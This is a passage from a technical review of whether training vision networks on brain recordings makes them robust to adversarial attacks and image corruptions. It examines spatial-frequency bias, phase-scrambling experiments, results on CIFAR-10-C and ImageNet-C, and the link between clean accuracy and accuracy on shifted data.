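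The mouse penalty acts directly on the similarities between the network's own responses, so there is no extra layer to absorb a meaningless target. A network that can't learn the shuffled values can best reduce the penalty by giving every pair of photographs roughly the average similarity, which is close to zero because the mouse responses are centred. This requires its responses to different photographs to be nearly at right angles to one another.

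The three-valued target imposes the same requirement on every pair with a pixel similarity between −0.8 and 0.8. Spreading photographs apart, which requires neither brain data nor correct pairs, could therefore explain part of the gain from both the shuffled mouse table and the pixel target. The additional benefit of the real mouse table would then come from information about which photographs belong close together.

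Shuffling the three-valued table would test this. Few pairs of different photographs are likely to have a similarity above 0.8. If 2% of the targets were 1 or −1, shuffling would leave about 96% of the table unchanged, so any loss of robustness would have to come from misplacing those few targets.

The VGG19 control result is hard to explain if a network only needs to know which photographs look alike. The VGG19 similarities came from the correct photographs and from a layer that resembles V1, yet in the L∞ norm they helped slightly less than the shuffled table. Perhaps a network that imitates the features of another ordinary network also acquires its weaknesses. The pixel explanation would be hard to defend if the VGG19 similarities matched pixel similarity as closely as the mouse similarities do.

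According to the original study's methods, the untrained predictor was a ResNet18 with random weights, so its output still depended on the image. Shao and colleagues nevertheless described this output in 2026 as unstructured noise. Training a network with this output as the target gave it representations unlike those of the other comparison networks but did not make it more robust. So changing a network's representations is not enough, even when each image has its own consistent target. But random features carry little information about objects, so the control can't show whether an informative target from another source would help.

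### Later brain areas and pixels

The ranking of brain areas is a second objection to the idea that pixel similarity is responsible for the benefit. If it were, V1 should have been the best guide in the fMRI study, because its responses stay closest to the pixels, but it was among the weakest. The ranking also seems stable, since Shao and colleagues found little variation across five training runs of each network.

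The comparison puts V1 at a disadvantage. V1 responses depend heavily on position, but the team attached every area's target to the end of the network, after a step that averages the features over the whole image and discards most information about position. A fairer test would attach V1 targets to early layers, as training usually did in the mouse study, and TO targets to late ones.

Pixel similarity may therefore explain much of the effect of mouse V1 data without explaining the effect of data from later human areas. Shao and colleagues (2026) conclude that the gains come from information "uniquely encoded" in the human visual system. Their controls support the weaker claim that the information has to be meaningful and match the image, but they don't show that only a brain can supply it. For example, TO guidance might work because it gives the network information about which objects a photograph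 contains and how they relate.

Manifold guidance doesn't resolve this, because Shao and colleagues took its targets from the brain as well.

### Human judgements as a substitute

People's judgements of what looks alike also provide such information and require no brain recordings. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used such judgements to retrain several large vision models. They started with 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people, who saw three pictures at a time and chose the odd one out.

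Those judgements covered only 1,854 pictures, so the team first trained a teacher model. They took SigLIP, which was trained on images and their captions, and learned a linear adjustment to fit its similarities to the human choices. This raised its agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%. The most they could expect was about 66.7%, because people don't always agree with one another.

The adjusted teacher then computed, for each of ten million triplets of ImageNet photographs, the probability that each of the three pairs was the most similar. If the similarities were 2 for a dog and a wolf, 1 for the dog and a fish, and 0 for the wolf and the fish, the probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The team trained other models to reproduce these probabilities while keeping their weights close to their original values.

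All the retrained models improved on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that models tend to misclassify, by up to 9.5 percentage points. They also improved on the BREEDS benchmarks, in which the test images come from different subgroups of a class than the training images. A model might learn "dog" from some breeds and then have to recognise others as dogs.

These gains in robustness come from training on clean images, but they were measured on unusual photographs. The main article reports no attacks with a limited perturbation size, so the results can't show whether human judgements have the same effect as brain recordings. The study by Peterson and colleagues is more relevant, because networks trained on people's soft labels resisted adversarial attacks better.

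It is also unclear whether the human judgements cause the gains in robustness. The robustness results compare each model before and after retraining, and the retrained models learned from a large, capable teacher model as well as from people. Muttenthaler and colleagues also trained a comparison model without the human alignment. Where the two models differed, people's judgements agreed with the aligned model much more often. We would need to compare those two models on ImageNet-A to find out how much of the 9.5-point gain comes from the human judgements.

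Adversarially trained networks show that robustness doesn't require human-like representations. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested 17 of RobustBench's most robust ImageNet models on 1,008 images. The models agreed with people's judgements 60.7% to 73.2% of the time, below the limit of about 86% to 88% set by human consistency. More robust models were not better aligned with people.

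*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found a similar result with monkey recordings. Nine adversarially trained models were no more similar to areas V4 and IT than ordinary models were. The adversarially trained models closely resembled one another, with an average similarity of 0.69, so adversarial training seems to lead to a shared solution that differs from both ordinary networks and the monkey brain.

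Networks can evidently become robust in more than one way, so when a network becomes both more brain-like and more robust, its similarity to the brain may not be the cause of its robustness.

### The missing control

None of these experiments compares a later brain area with an equally informative target from another source. The photographs in the fMRI study come from a public collection that includes written captions, which could provide such a target. Researchers could use a language model to convert each caption into a list of numbers, then reduce these lists to the same number of dimensions as the TO responses. They could then train a ResNet18 to predict the reduced lists from the 8,859 photographs that Shao and colleagues used to train the TO predictor.

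The caption target would also have to be as noisy as the brain data, since cleaner targets give larger gains. The team could add noise to the numbers until the new predictor was only as accurate as the TO predictor. New networks would then learn from either the captions or TO, with the target attached to the same layer and the same penalty strength.

If both groups resisted AutoAttack equally well, brain recordings would be a convenient but not a necessary source of information about objects. If the TO networks remained more robust, that would be much better evidence that the recordings contain information that descriptions of the objects lack. Training a third group on human similarity judgements could show whether that information is also available from people's behaviour.

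## Whether low-frequency reliance causes the robustness

Training a network with mouse recordings, pixel similarities or human brain scans shifts it towards low spatial frequencies and makes it more robust. The shift might only correlate with the robustness, because some other change in the network produces both. Or the shift alone might produce some or all of the gain. A survey of existing networks can't distinguish between these possibilities. In 2026 Shao and colleagues tried to do so by giving networks the shift without the brain data.

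### Which frequencies go with robustness

Shao and colleagues began with the seven brain-guided and four comparison networks of the earlier fMRI study. They attacked each network with PGD at a budget of 4/255, kept the perturbations that turned a correct answer into a wrong one (about 1,900 per network), and measured how their power was spread over six frequency bands. In every network, the power was low at the lowest frequencies and rose towards the highest.

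Within that common pattern there were small differences, and they lined up with robustness. For each band, the team took the change in a network's share of power relative to the ordinary network and correlated it with the gain in robustness across the other ten networks. Four bands gave a significant result:

| Band (cycles per image) | Rank correlation with the gain in robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
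| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

A rank correlation compares only the order of the networks. With ten networks, 0.98 means that the order by reliance on the 28–56 band matches the order by robustness, except for two pairs of neighbours that are swapped. The frequency profiles looked much the same with other budgets, the L2 norm and FGSM.

The frequency band most closely tied to robustness has waves only 4 to 8 pixels long in an image 224 pixels wide, and it is next to the band most closely tied to fragility. These results therefore don't fit a simple scale from safe low frequencies to fragile high ones.

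The four correlations are also less independent than they look, because a network's shares of power add up to 100%, so a smaller share in the top band means a larger combined share in the others. The result for 7–14 cycles is weak anyway, with a p-value of 0.033. If the six bands were independent, chance alone would produce a p-value that low in at least one of them nearly a fifth of the time.

### The human channel

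People seem to depend on the 28–56 band. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, asked 14 people to sort photographs into 16 categories. The photographs had a fifth of their normal contrast and contained noise confined to one octave, a band whose top frequency is twice its bottom one. For each octave, the team worked out how strong the noise had to be to reduce accuracy to 50%. Noise at around 28 to 56 cycles per image impaired recognition the most, and noise far from that band had little effect. This "human channel" was one octave wide, about as narrow as the band people use to recognise letters.

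The team gave the same test to 76 neural networks. Every network's channel was more than twice as wide as the human one, ranging from 2.3 octaves in a vision transformer to almost 6 in an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The networks therefore failed under coarse and fine noise that did not reduce people's accuracy.

In the study by Subramanian and colleagues, the more robust of the adversarially trained networks had wider channels, and across all 76 networks, channel width had no significant relation to accuracy under attack. These results run against their suggestion that a narrower channel might make networks more robust, and against Shao and colleagues' use of the study as evidence that concentrating on the human channel goes with robustness. Before 2026, then, the human channel was a plausible idea from human vision with little support from networks.

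The human channel's possible role in robustness still needed testing, because earlier work on low frequencies had not ruled it out. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels on a 224-pixel image leaves half the amplitude at 28 cycles per image and 6% at 56, so some of the robustness credited to low frequencies could have come from the part of the human channel that a blur lets through.

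### Scrambling the other frequencies

To separate the two bands, Shao and colleagues trained new ResNet-18s without brain data on the same 50 ImageNet categories, and altered some of the training images. The alteration moves waves about without changing their strength. For each wave, the team combined its original phase φ with a random phase r, using a mask M that runs from 0 to 1 depending on the frequency:

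new phase = angle of [ M·e^(iφ) + (1 − M)·e^(ir) ].

The wave stays in place where M is 1, moves to a random position where M is 0, and moves part of the way there for values in between. If the original phase is 0° and the random one is 90°, M = 0.8 gives about 14° and M = 0.5 gives 45°. The scrambled image contains as much fine detail as the original, but the detail outside the chosen band no longer depicts the object.

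Blurring would have been simpler, but it only removes fine detail from some images, and a network can still use that detail wherever it remains. Scrambling replaces it with misleading detail, so a network that relies on fine detail makes mistakes during training. The team also tried ordinary filtering, which shifted the networks' reliance less precisely and didn't improve robustness.

The main experiment had four conditions:

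| Condition | Frequencies that keep their structure |
|---|---|
| Human channel | One octave centred on about 40 cycles per image |
| Extreme low | Below about 3.5 cycles per image |
| Fixed low-pass | A gradual curve that falls to one half at 28 cycles per image |
| Mixed low-pass | A different curve for each image, falling to one half somewhere between 5 and 42 cycles per image |

In the first three conditions, the team altered 30% of the images for a weak bias and 50% for a strong one. The mixed condition follows a training scheme from *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* (Jang and Tong, 2024), and its strong version altered 80% of the images.

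If the human channel protects a network, the first condition should help most. If low frequencies protect it, the first condition should have little effect and the others should help. If both matter, the two low-pass masks should help most, because they preserve the low frequencies and part of the human channel.

The perturbations against the new networks shifted into the intended bands, so the training had changed what the networks relied on. But the networks biased towards the human channel became less robust than ordinary ones, and the stronger bias reduced robustness more. The networks biased towards low frequencies were as robust as ordinary ones or slightly more so. So although reliance on the human channel correlates almost perfectly with robustness in the brain-guided networks, increasing it this way does not make networks more robust.

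The human-channel condition is confounded because its images also have scrambled low frequencies. Training on them taught the networks to rely less on coarse structure as well as to use the middle band, and the first change, rather than the second, may have reduced their robustness.

A reverse test suggests that low-frequency reliance caused some of the robustness. The team scrambled a single band and left the rest of the image intact. Scrambling the human channel lowered robustness, but scrambling the frequencies below 3.5 cycles lowered it more. This suggests that the coarsest frequencies matter more to robustness than the human channel does. The losses don't measure how much each band contributes by itself, though, because a network deprived of one band can rely on another, including the fragile fine detail.

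The team also trained networks to favour both bands, as the brain-guided networks do, but the newly trained networks were again less robust than ordinary ones. However, each altered image kept either the human channel or the lowest frequencies, so half of the altered images still had scrambled low frequencies. Preserving both bands in the same image would be a cleaner test, and the images would look more like photographs.

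### How much low frequencies could contribute

The low-frequency conditions produced small gains, so low-frequency reliance may contribute to the robustness. To estimate how much, Shao and colleagues trained two more low-frequency networks with the older recipe. This made the comparison with the brain-guided networks fair, because those networks had also started from pretrained weights rather than random ones. Pretrained weights bring frequency preferences that are hard to override, so the researchers altered 80% of the images in the extreme low condition.

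| Network | Shift towards low frequencies, relative to the brain-guided networks | Robustness to PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme low | About twice as large | No better than any brain-guided network |
| Mixed low-pass | Up to four times as large | Equal to the network guided by LO |

LO is the lateral occipital region, one of the later areas in the study. The network guided by LO scans had barely shifted towards low frequencies, yet it was as robust as the network that had shifted the most. If robustness rose in proportion to the shift, a shift of the size seen in brain-guided networks would account for about a quarter of the LO network's gain, and its own shift would account for less. So the LO scans must help mainly in some other way.

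Shao and colleagues call the gains from low-frequency training modest. They are modest for such a large shift, but not compared with the gains from brain guidance, since LO was one of the better guides. The result doesn't prove that low-frequency reliance produced the gains, because the network had trained mostly on distorted images, and practice at ignoring misleading detail could protect it in ways that the frequency measure doesn't capture.

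Robustness also may not increase in proportion to the shift towards low frequencies. Li and colleagues found that an intermediate amount of blur gave the best accuracy on corrupted images, and a fourfold shift may likewise have gone past the best point for resisting attacks. Testing networks with shifts from very small to very large would show whether the first small shift improves robustness more than later increases do.

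The fixed low-pass condition is a fairly mild test because it uses the same 1.5-pixel setting that Li and colleagues used on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images. At that setting, the filter's response falls to one half at 4 cycles per image on CIFAR-10, compared with 28 in the new experiment. Li and colleagues doubled the setting to 3 pixels for their own ImageNet network.

The method of imposing the bias also matters. In *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases*, a conference abstract on the same question, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) used filters and added noise instead of phase scrambling. They concluded that the biases "fail to improve adversarial robustness" in all conditions. The full study found small gains from phase scrambling, which supports a weaker conclusion.

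Chan and colleagues found a similar result with a penalty on the network's gradients that favours low frequencies. The penalty improved robustness to attacks only in networks that were also trained on FGSM examples. In those networks, the opposite penalty, which favours high frequencies, lowered robustness to PGD. This is consistent with low-frequency reliance contributing to robustness but not being enough on its own.

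### Frequency bias and resemblance to the brain

Shao and colleagues suspected that frequency training teaches a network which frequencies to use but not which features to look for. If so, it should do little to make the network's representations more like the brain's. To test this, they showed each network 1,000 photographs, measured the distance between every pair of responses in the last hidden layer, and compared the ranking of these distances with the ranking in one volunteer's V1, V4 and TO.

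Most of the frequency-biased networks resembled the brain no more than the ordinary network did. The strong mixed condition slightly increased similarity to V1 and V4, but by much less than brain guidance did. None of the conditions clearly increased similarity to TO. The networks trained to favour both bands showed no increase there, even though their frequency profile was the closest to that of the brain-guided networks.

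The comparison favours the brain-guided networks, because their training had matched the scans through that same layer. The comparison may also miss changes earlier in the network. Jang and Tong trained eight convolutional architectures on a mixture of sharp and blurred photographs, then searched all the layers for the best match with human brain scans. The best match was usually in the middle of the network, where the blur-trained networks resembled areas V1 to V4 more closely than ordinary networks did. The blur-trained networks also predicted the responses of single neurons in macaque V1 and V2 better, but not in V4 or IT.

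A low-frequency bias can therefore make a network more like early visual cortex. There is less evidence that it makes a network more like the later visual areas, which were the better guides.

### Networks trained only on low frequencies

Another way to test whether low-frequency reliance suffices is to remove everything else from the training images. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* describes ResNet18s trained on images without any waves finer than 8 cycles per image along either axis (16 for Tiny ImageNet). The team then ran a 20-step PGD attack on complete, unfiltered images:

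| Dataset | Ordinary training | Low-pass images | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.05% | 51.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 0% | 27.81% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0% | 0% | 23.33% |

The low-pass CIFAR-10 network classified clean images nearly as well as the ordinary one, with 92.03% accuracy compared with 94.43%. It failed under attack because the attacker could also use low frequencies. The perturbations against it were concentrated below the cut-off, in the band the network had learned to use.

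With everything finer than 4 cycles removed from the CIFAR-10 test images, the adversarially trained network still classified 57.8% correctly, compared with 45.3% for the low-pass network and 17.9% for the ordinary one. Adversarial training evidently finds patterns at very low frequencies that training on low-pass images misses. This supports the distinction between which frequencies a network uses and which patterns it uses within them.

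Attacks can also succeed at low frequencies. Sharma and Ding (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, attacked the leading defences from a 2017 competition and found that adversarially trained ImageNet models were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones. However, people can see such perturbations at the competition's limit of 16/255.

The zeros in the table show that low-frequency training falls far short of adversarial training, but they are much weaker evidence about brain data. The team reports a PGD budget of 8/255, at which the mouse-trained network would also score close to zero. Small gains appear only at small budgets. Jang and Tong used an L∞ budget of 0.001, or about 0.26/255, and found that strong blur training raised accuracy under PGD from 13.6% to 19.6%. With an L2 budget of 1, accuracy rose from 4.5% to 12.0%.

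### A visual diet modelled on childhood

Blur may also be the wrong thing to imitate. Newborns have blurred vision, but they also see little colour and miss faint contrasts. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) combined published measurements of all three abilities into a schedule that runs from birth to age 25. The networks were trained on heavily degraded images at first and nearly normal ones at the end.

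The contrast part of the schedule breaks each image into waves and deletes those whose power is below a threshold. The threshold falls as the simulated child ages. This removes faint patterns and keeps strong ones at any frequency, whereas a blur weakens fine patterns, even strong ones.

A ResNet-50 trained this way kept 39% accuracy under PGD, compared with 11% for the same network trained on sharp images. The gain is larger than Jang and Tong's, but the perturbation budget was again only 0.001. Lu and colleagues also report gains under "black-box attacks", but these attacks added random noise and didn't search for perturbations that cause errors. A gradient-free search would be a better check on the PGD result.

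The team then trained networks with only one ability developing at a time. Contrast contributed most to robustness against attacks and most corruptions, while blur alone helped mainly with blurred and compressed images. Contrast also increased the networks' preference for shape over texture more than blur did. On pictures whose shape and texture indicated different classes, the share of shape-based choices was 0.34 after ordinary training, 0.41 with blur alone, 0.73 with contrast alone and 0.85 with all three abilities.

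These results count against blurring alone as the cause of the robustness, but they don't rule out low-frequency reliance. In natural photographs, the waves with the least power are mostly high-frequency ones. If power fell exactly in inverse proportion to the square of frequency, deleting every wave with less than 1/400 of the strongest wave's power would remove everything above 20 times that wave's frequency, just as a low-pass filter would. Real photographs are less regular, so a sharp outline can survive while a faint, coarse texture disappears. Lu and colleagues argue that keeping waves by power rather than frequency matters because weak low-frequency waves carry little information about shape. Comparing the perturbations that fool the contrast-trained and blur-trained networks would show whether the two kinds of training shift frequency reliance by the same amount.

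The order of the stages may matter as well. When the team shuffled the schedule, the networks were trained on the same kinds of degradation but relied less on shape. Jang and Tong had found earlier that networks trained on blurred images first and sharp ones later soon lose the ability to recognise blurred objects. Blur that disappears during training may therefore have little lasting effect, while the contrast schedule seems to have one. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) takes a related approach, training networks on unlabelled videos in stages of colour, sharpness and smooth motion, and reports better robustness to corruptions.

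### A filter and a preference are different things

Li and colleagues put a fixed blur layer in front of a network, which improved robustness more clearly than training on altered images does. A likely reason is that the layer stays in place during the attack and weakens the perturbation's high-frequency components, whatever the network has learned. Training on altered images changes only which features the network relies on. The whole perturbation still reaches the first trainable layer at test time, so an attacker can exploit any sensitivity to fine detail that remains after training.

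This explanation is an inference from separate experiments, but there are good reasons to expect some sensitivity to high frequencies to remain. In most of Shao and colleagues' conditions, at least half of the training images were intact, so fine detail was still useful. Even in a network trained only on low-pass images, a small filter that learns to detect a wave of 7 cycles per image will also respond to one of 9.

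*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) blurred the test images without changing the networks' weights. An ordinary ResNet-101 then chose shape over texture 80% of the time, compared with just over 60% for Jang and Tong's networks trained with strong blur. In a large image-and-text model, blurring the test images made the pattern of errors more like that of humans, but lowered accuracy on distorted images from 78% to 72%. The study examined resemblance to people rather than attacks, so its results support only the general point that a filter at test time has a larger effect than a learned preference.

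Two other papers connect fixed smoothing with robustness to attacks. *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025) reports that networks with fixed random filters become significantly more robust when those filters are smoothed. Training can't undo the smoothing because it never changes the filters. The defence in *Dithering Defense* (2026) rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels, spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels, and then blurs the result. A model's accuracy under attack was 6.42% with eight levels and no blur, compared with 79.55% with three levels and a blur. An attacker who knew about the defence lowered the higher figure only to 77.33%.

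A filter can also make a model seem more robust than it is. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) found that a filter that smooths an image but spares strong edges gave only modest protection on its own. Part of the gain from combining it with noise and adversarial training seems to come from gradient masking, because the extra benefit at large budgets disappeared under an attack designed for the defence. Shao and colleagues raise a similar concern about Li and colleagues' blur layer, which changes the gradients used in both training and attacks, although masking is less likely with a linear layer.

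To test this directly, researchers could train a single network with a blur layer, then measure its minimum perturbation size before and after removing the layer. If the inference is right, removing the layer should eliminate most of the gain. They could also add the layer to a network trained on scrambled images, which should make that network more robust.

Neural-data regularisation adds no filter to the network, so the full perturbation still reaches it, and any protection it gets from relying on low frequencies must be learned. The robustness gained by adding a blur layer is therefore a poor guide to how much a learned preference for low frequencies can help.

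### How far the result reaches

Shao and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence so far that a low-frequency preference is not enough to explain the effect of human brain scans on robustness. It covers one architecture, ResNet-18, and 50 categories. The correlations come from ten networks, each trained once, although the frequency-biased networks were trained five times each. The team measured robustness only with PGD attacks, at budgets from 1/255 to 7/255.

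The intervention was also crude, because it pushed a whole network towards one part of the spectrum, whereas neurons in even a small area of visual cortex prefer many different frequencies. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that a network may need a built-in mixture of frequency preferences to benefit as the brain does. They favour an explanation based on the geometry of representations, but ruling out frequency as the main cause doesn't show that geometry is responsible.

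Reliance on low frequencies could explain more of the robustness gained from mouse data than from fMRI data. The fMRI-guided networks gained robustness with only small shifts in frequency, but the mouse-trained network's half-power frequency fell substantially. To test this, researchers could train a ResNet18 on scrambled CIFAR-10 images until its half-power frequency had fallen as far as the mouse-trained network's, then compare the two networks' minimum perturbation sizes on the same greyscale images with the same attack.

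## Whether one explanation can cover both corruptions and attacks

Networks trained with brain data tolerate more noise and slightly larger adversarial perturbations than ordinary ones, which suggests that both gains have a single cause. But the same networks gain much less on other corruptions, such as fog and low contrast, and in one test they did worse. Other kinds of clean training improve performance on corrupted images with no sign that they make networks hard to attack.

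### Results by type of corruption

In 2023 Li and colleagues sorted the 15 standard corruptions by the spatial frequencies they mainly affect. The high-frequency group contains Gaussian noise, shot noise (the grain of a photograph taken in poor light) and impulse noise (random pixels with extreme values). The medium-frequency group contains four kinds of blur, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. The low-frequency group contains snow, frost, fog, brightness and contrast. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, the mouse-trained and monkey-trained networks were more accurate than ordinary ones, and both gained most on high-frequency noise.

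Machiraju, Choung and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition*, obtained a less favourable result. They compared a mouse-regularised network with ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same architecture. Averaging their CIFAR-10-C accuracies within the three groups gives:

| Corruptions | Ordinary | Mouse data | Adversarial training (4/255) |
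|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency | 48.6% | 66.8% | 81.7% |
| Medium-frequency | 74.5% | 71.4% | 84.0% |
| Low-frequency | 83.4% | 71.9% | 73.2% |
| All 15 | 72.3% | 70.6% | 80.0% |

Using the mouse data raised accuracy by 18 percentage points under noise but lowered it by more than 11 on the low-frequency group. In fog, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 71.6%. Glass blur was an exception in the medium group, and accuracy on it rose from 48.9% to 71.9%.

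The two studies agree about noise but disagree about the overall average, possibly because they used different test images. Li and colleagues tested on greyscale corruptions to match the networks' greyscale training images, but Machiraju and colleagues don't mention doing so. If they used colour images, that could have lowered the mouse-trained network's accuracy on everything.

One of the penalties that Jain and colleagues tried helped with fog and frost but not with noise, so training on brain data does not always produce this pattern.

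### Why noise goes with attacks and fog does not

Tiny, deliberate attacks and large, random Gaussian noise are related mathematically. Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at a distance m. Noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel moves the image towards or away from the boundary by a random amount, also with standard deviation σ. The chance of an error is therefore Φ(−m/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z standard deviations.

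In the 2019 mouse experiment, the median m was 0.09 for the ordinary network and 0.13 for the regularised one. With σ = 0.1, the formula gives error rates of 18% and 10%. The noise has a total length of about 3.2 on a greyscale CIFAR-10 image, about 35 times the length of the smallest attack, but nearly all of it runs parallel to the boundary and so doesn't push the image across. The formula is only approximate because real boundaries curve, but it shows how one change in the network could improve performance on both noise and attacks.

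Fog adds a smooth, pale pattern to an image, whereas random noise moves the image in every direction. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, a classifier that uses either feature alone is 97.7% accurate, but the low-frequency feature varies ten times as much as the high-frequency one. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 in both features lowers the low-frequency classifier's accuracy to 97.5% and the high-frequency classifier's to 81.4%. If fog adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 to the low-frequency feature only, the low-frequency classifier's accuracy falls to 81.4% and the high-frequency classifier's stays at 97.7%.

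Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found this trade-off in real networks. They trained ImageNet networks with a fixed filter in front that removed either the high or the low frequencies:

| Test images | No filter | Low frequencies kept | High frequencies kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 49.0% | 39.8% |
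| Glass blur | 41.9% | 60.0% | 34.6% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 40.3% | 64.6% |
| Contrast | 44.5% | 34.7% | 49.1% |

Keeping the low frequencies improved accuracy under noise and blur but lowered it in fog and at low contrast. Keeping the high frequencies had the opposite effect, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy on every corruption, though less in fog than under noise.

Adversarial training and training on noisy images both make networks rely more on low frequencies, as the low-frequency filter does. When Yin and colleagues added noise only to the very lowest frequencies, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network made fewer than half as many errors as networks trained with either method.

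Frequency doesn't explain everything about fog. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to individual low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The noise matched fog's frequencies but not its spatial structure. Yin and colleagues suggest that the training also failed because a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, since natural images carry so much of their information at low frequencies.

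Low contrast is also a puzzle for the frequency account. Reducing contrast weakens every wave by the same proportion, so a network that relies on fine detail loses just as much of its signal as one that relies on coarse patterns. A possible explanation is that robust networks have learned to ignore faint differences. If an object is 100 brightness levels lighter than its background and the contrast falls to a tenth, the difference shrinks to 10 levels. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 levels could erase it by moving each side 5 levels towards the other, so adversarial training discourages a network from using differences that small. If this is right, robust networks should have trouble at low contrast whichever frequencies they rely on.

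### Adversarially trained networks on corrupted images

If one property protected networks from both corruptions and attacks, adversarially trained networks should have the most of it and so handle corruptions well. They beat ordinary networks on average on CIFAR-10-C, but the two adversarially trained networks in Li and colleagues' survey did worse than an ordinary network on ImageNet-C.

Adversarial training can lower accuracy on corrupted images, and lower accuracy on clean images is only part of the reason. Machiraju and colleagues measured an average accuracy on corrupted images of 38.1% for an ordinary ImageNet network, 31.1% for one adversarially trained at 4/255, and 23.2% for one trained at 8/255. Compared with the ordinary network, the 4/255 network's accuracy was about a fifth lower on brightness changes, the mildest corruption (50.8% versus 65.2%), but more than four-fifths lower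 in fog (7.0% versus 43.4%). Its contrast result was almost as bad. It improved only on glass blur, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Even on CIFAR-10, whether adversarial training helps with corruptions depends on how one averages the results. Yin and colleagues found that it raised mean accuracy over the corruptions from 77% to 81%. But the usual benchmark score divides a network's error rate on each corruption by an ordinary network's and then averages the ratios, and on that score the adversarially trained network was 8% worse. Its error rate on the brightness corruption rose from 5% to 13%, and that ratio of about 2.6 outweighed large gains on harder corruptions.

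A network can improve on both noise and fog. AutoAugment, which trains on a varied mix of transformed images, raised average accuracy to 86%, with 95% in fog. Although this method doesn't use a clean-data objective, its results show that the trade-off between noise and fog comes from particular training methods, not from the corruptions themselves.

### A mixture of low and middle frequencies

Machiraju and colleagues propose that brain-inspired networks escape the trade-off by using middle frequencies as well as low ones. Besides the mouse-regularised network, they tested three networks with changes to their design:

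- Retina samples the image more finely at its centre of gaze than at the edges.
- VOneNet starts with fixed filters modelled on V1 and adds random noise to their output.
- CNNF uses feedback connections to reconstruct its own earlier activity and correct it.

They attacked all four with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. At budgets of up to 1/255, the brain-inspired networks were about as robust as adversarially trained ones, and sometimes more so. At 4/255 and 8/255, they were much less robust. When the team tested the networks on blurred images and gradually restored finer detail, the brain-inspired networks gained most as the middle frequencies returned.

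Of the four networks, only CNNF clearly handles fog and contrast well. It rose from 80.1% to 89.5% in fog and from 59.9% to 90.1% on contrast. Retina barely changed on either, and the mouse-regularised network and VOneNet lost at least 8 points on both. The team argues that this mixture of frequencies explains good performance on fog and contrast, but all four networks use it, so CNNF's feedback is a more likely reason for its success. The networks that Shao and colleagues trained to favour both low and middle frequencies were also easier to attack than ordinary ones.

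### Measuring gains against clean accuracy

A network that classifies clean images better usually classifies altered ones better too, so higher accuracy on corrupted images may only reflect a better classifier overall. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) measured this relation in more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. For many changes in the test data, a model's accuracy on the original test set almost determined its accuracy on the new one. Changing the architecture, training time or number of training images changed both accuracies, but models usually stayed close to the same line relating the two.

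The line is straight only after a conversion that expresses each accuracy as a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Miller and colleagues derived the line for linear classifiers and two bell-shaped classes:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(original accuracy).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the conversion, α is the factor by which the change in data shrinks the distance between the classes, and γ is the factor by which it widens their spread. If the spread doubles (γ = 2) and the distance stays the same, an accuracy of 97.7% falls to 84.1%, and an accuracy of 93.3% falls to 77.3%.

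The data may also shift in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, that direction is almost at right angles to the one the classifier uses, so the shift has almost no effect. This reasoning doesn't apply to an attacker, who chooses the direction after seeing the classifier. Networks with the same clean accuracy can therefore differ greatly under attack.

The strength of the relation also varies among corruptions. For CIFAR-10 models, clean accuracy explained 99% of the variation in accuracy under fog (on the converted scale) but only 44% under Gaussian noise. The cat and dog example shows why noise is different. The low-frequency and high-frequency classifiers are equally accurate on clean images, but equal noise in both features does much more damage to the feature with little variance. When Miller and colleagues added noise with the same pattern of variances as the images,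 clean accuracy explained 93% of the variation.

Neural-data regularisation helps most under noise, where networks with equal clean accuracy can differ most. Clean accuracy fell slightly in the 2019 experiment, so it can't explain the gain under noise. But much of the loss in fog may reflect a general drop in accuracy. In tests by Machiraju and colleagues, mouse training lowered accuracy on brightness changes from 92.9% to 81.5%. If brightness stands in for clean accuracy, and fog accuracy is proportional to clean accuracy, as in the formula, a network with that general loss should score about 77% in fog. The mouse-trained network scored 71.6%, so only about 5 of the 17 points lost seem specific to fog. The estimate is rough, partly because brightness is itself a low-frequency corruption.

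The linear relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data does not always hold. Models with 95% accuracy on tissue images from the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on images from a new hospital. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the relation.

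### Predicting rotations

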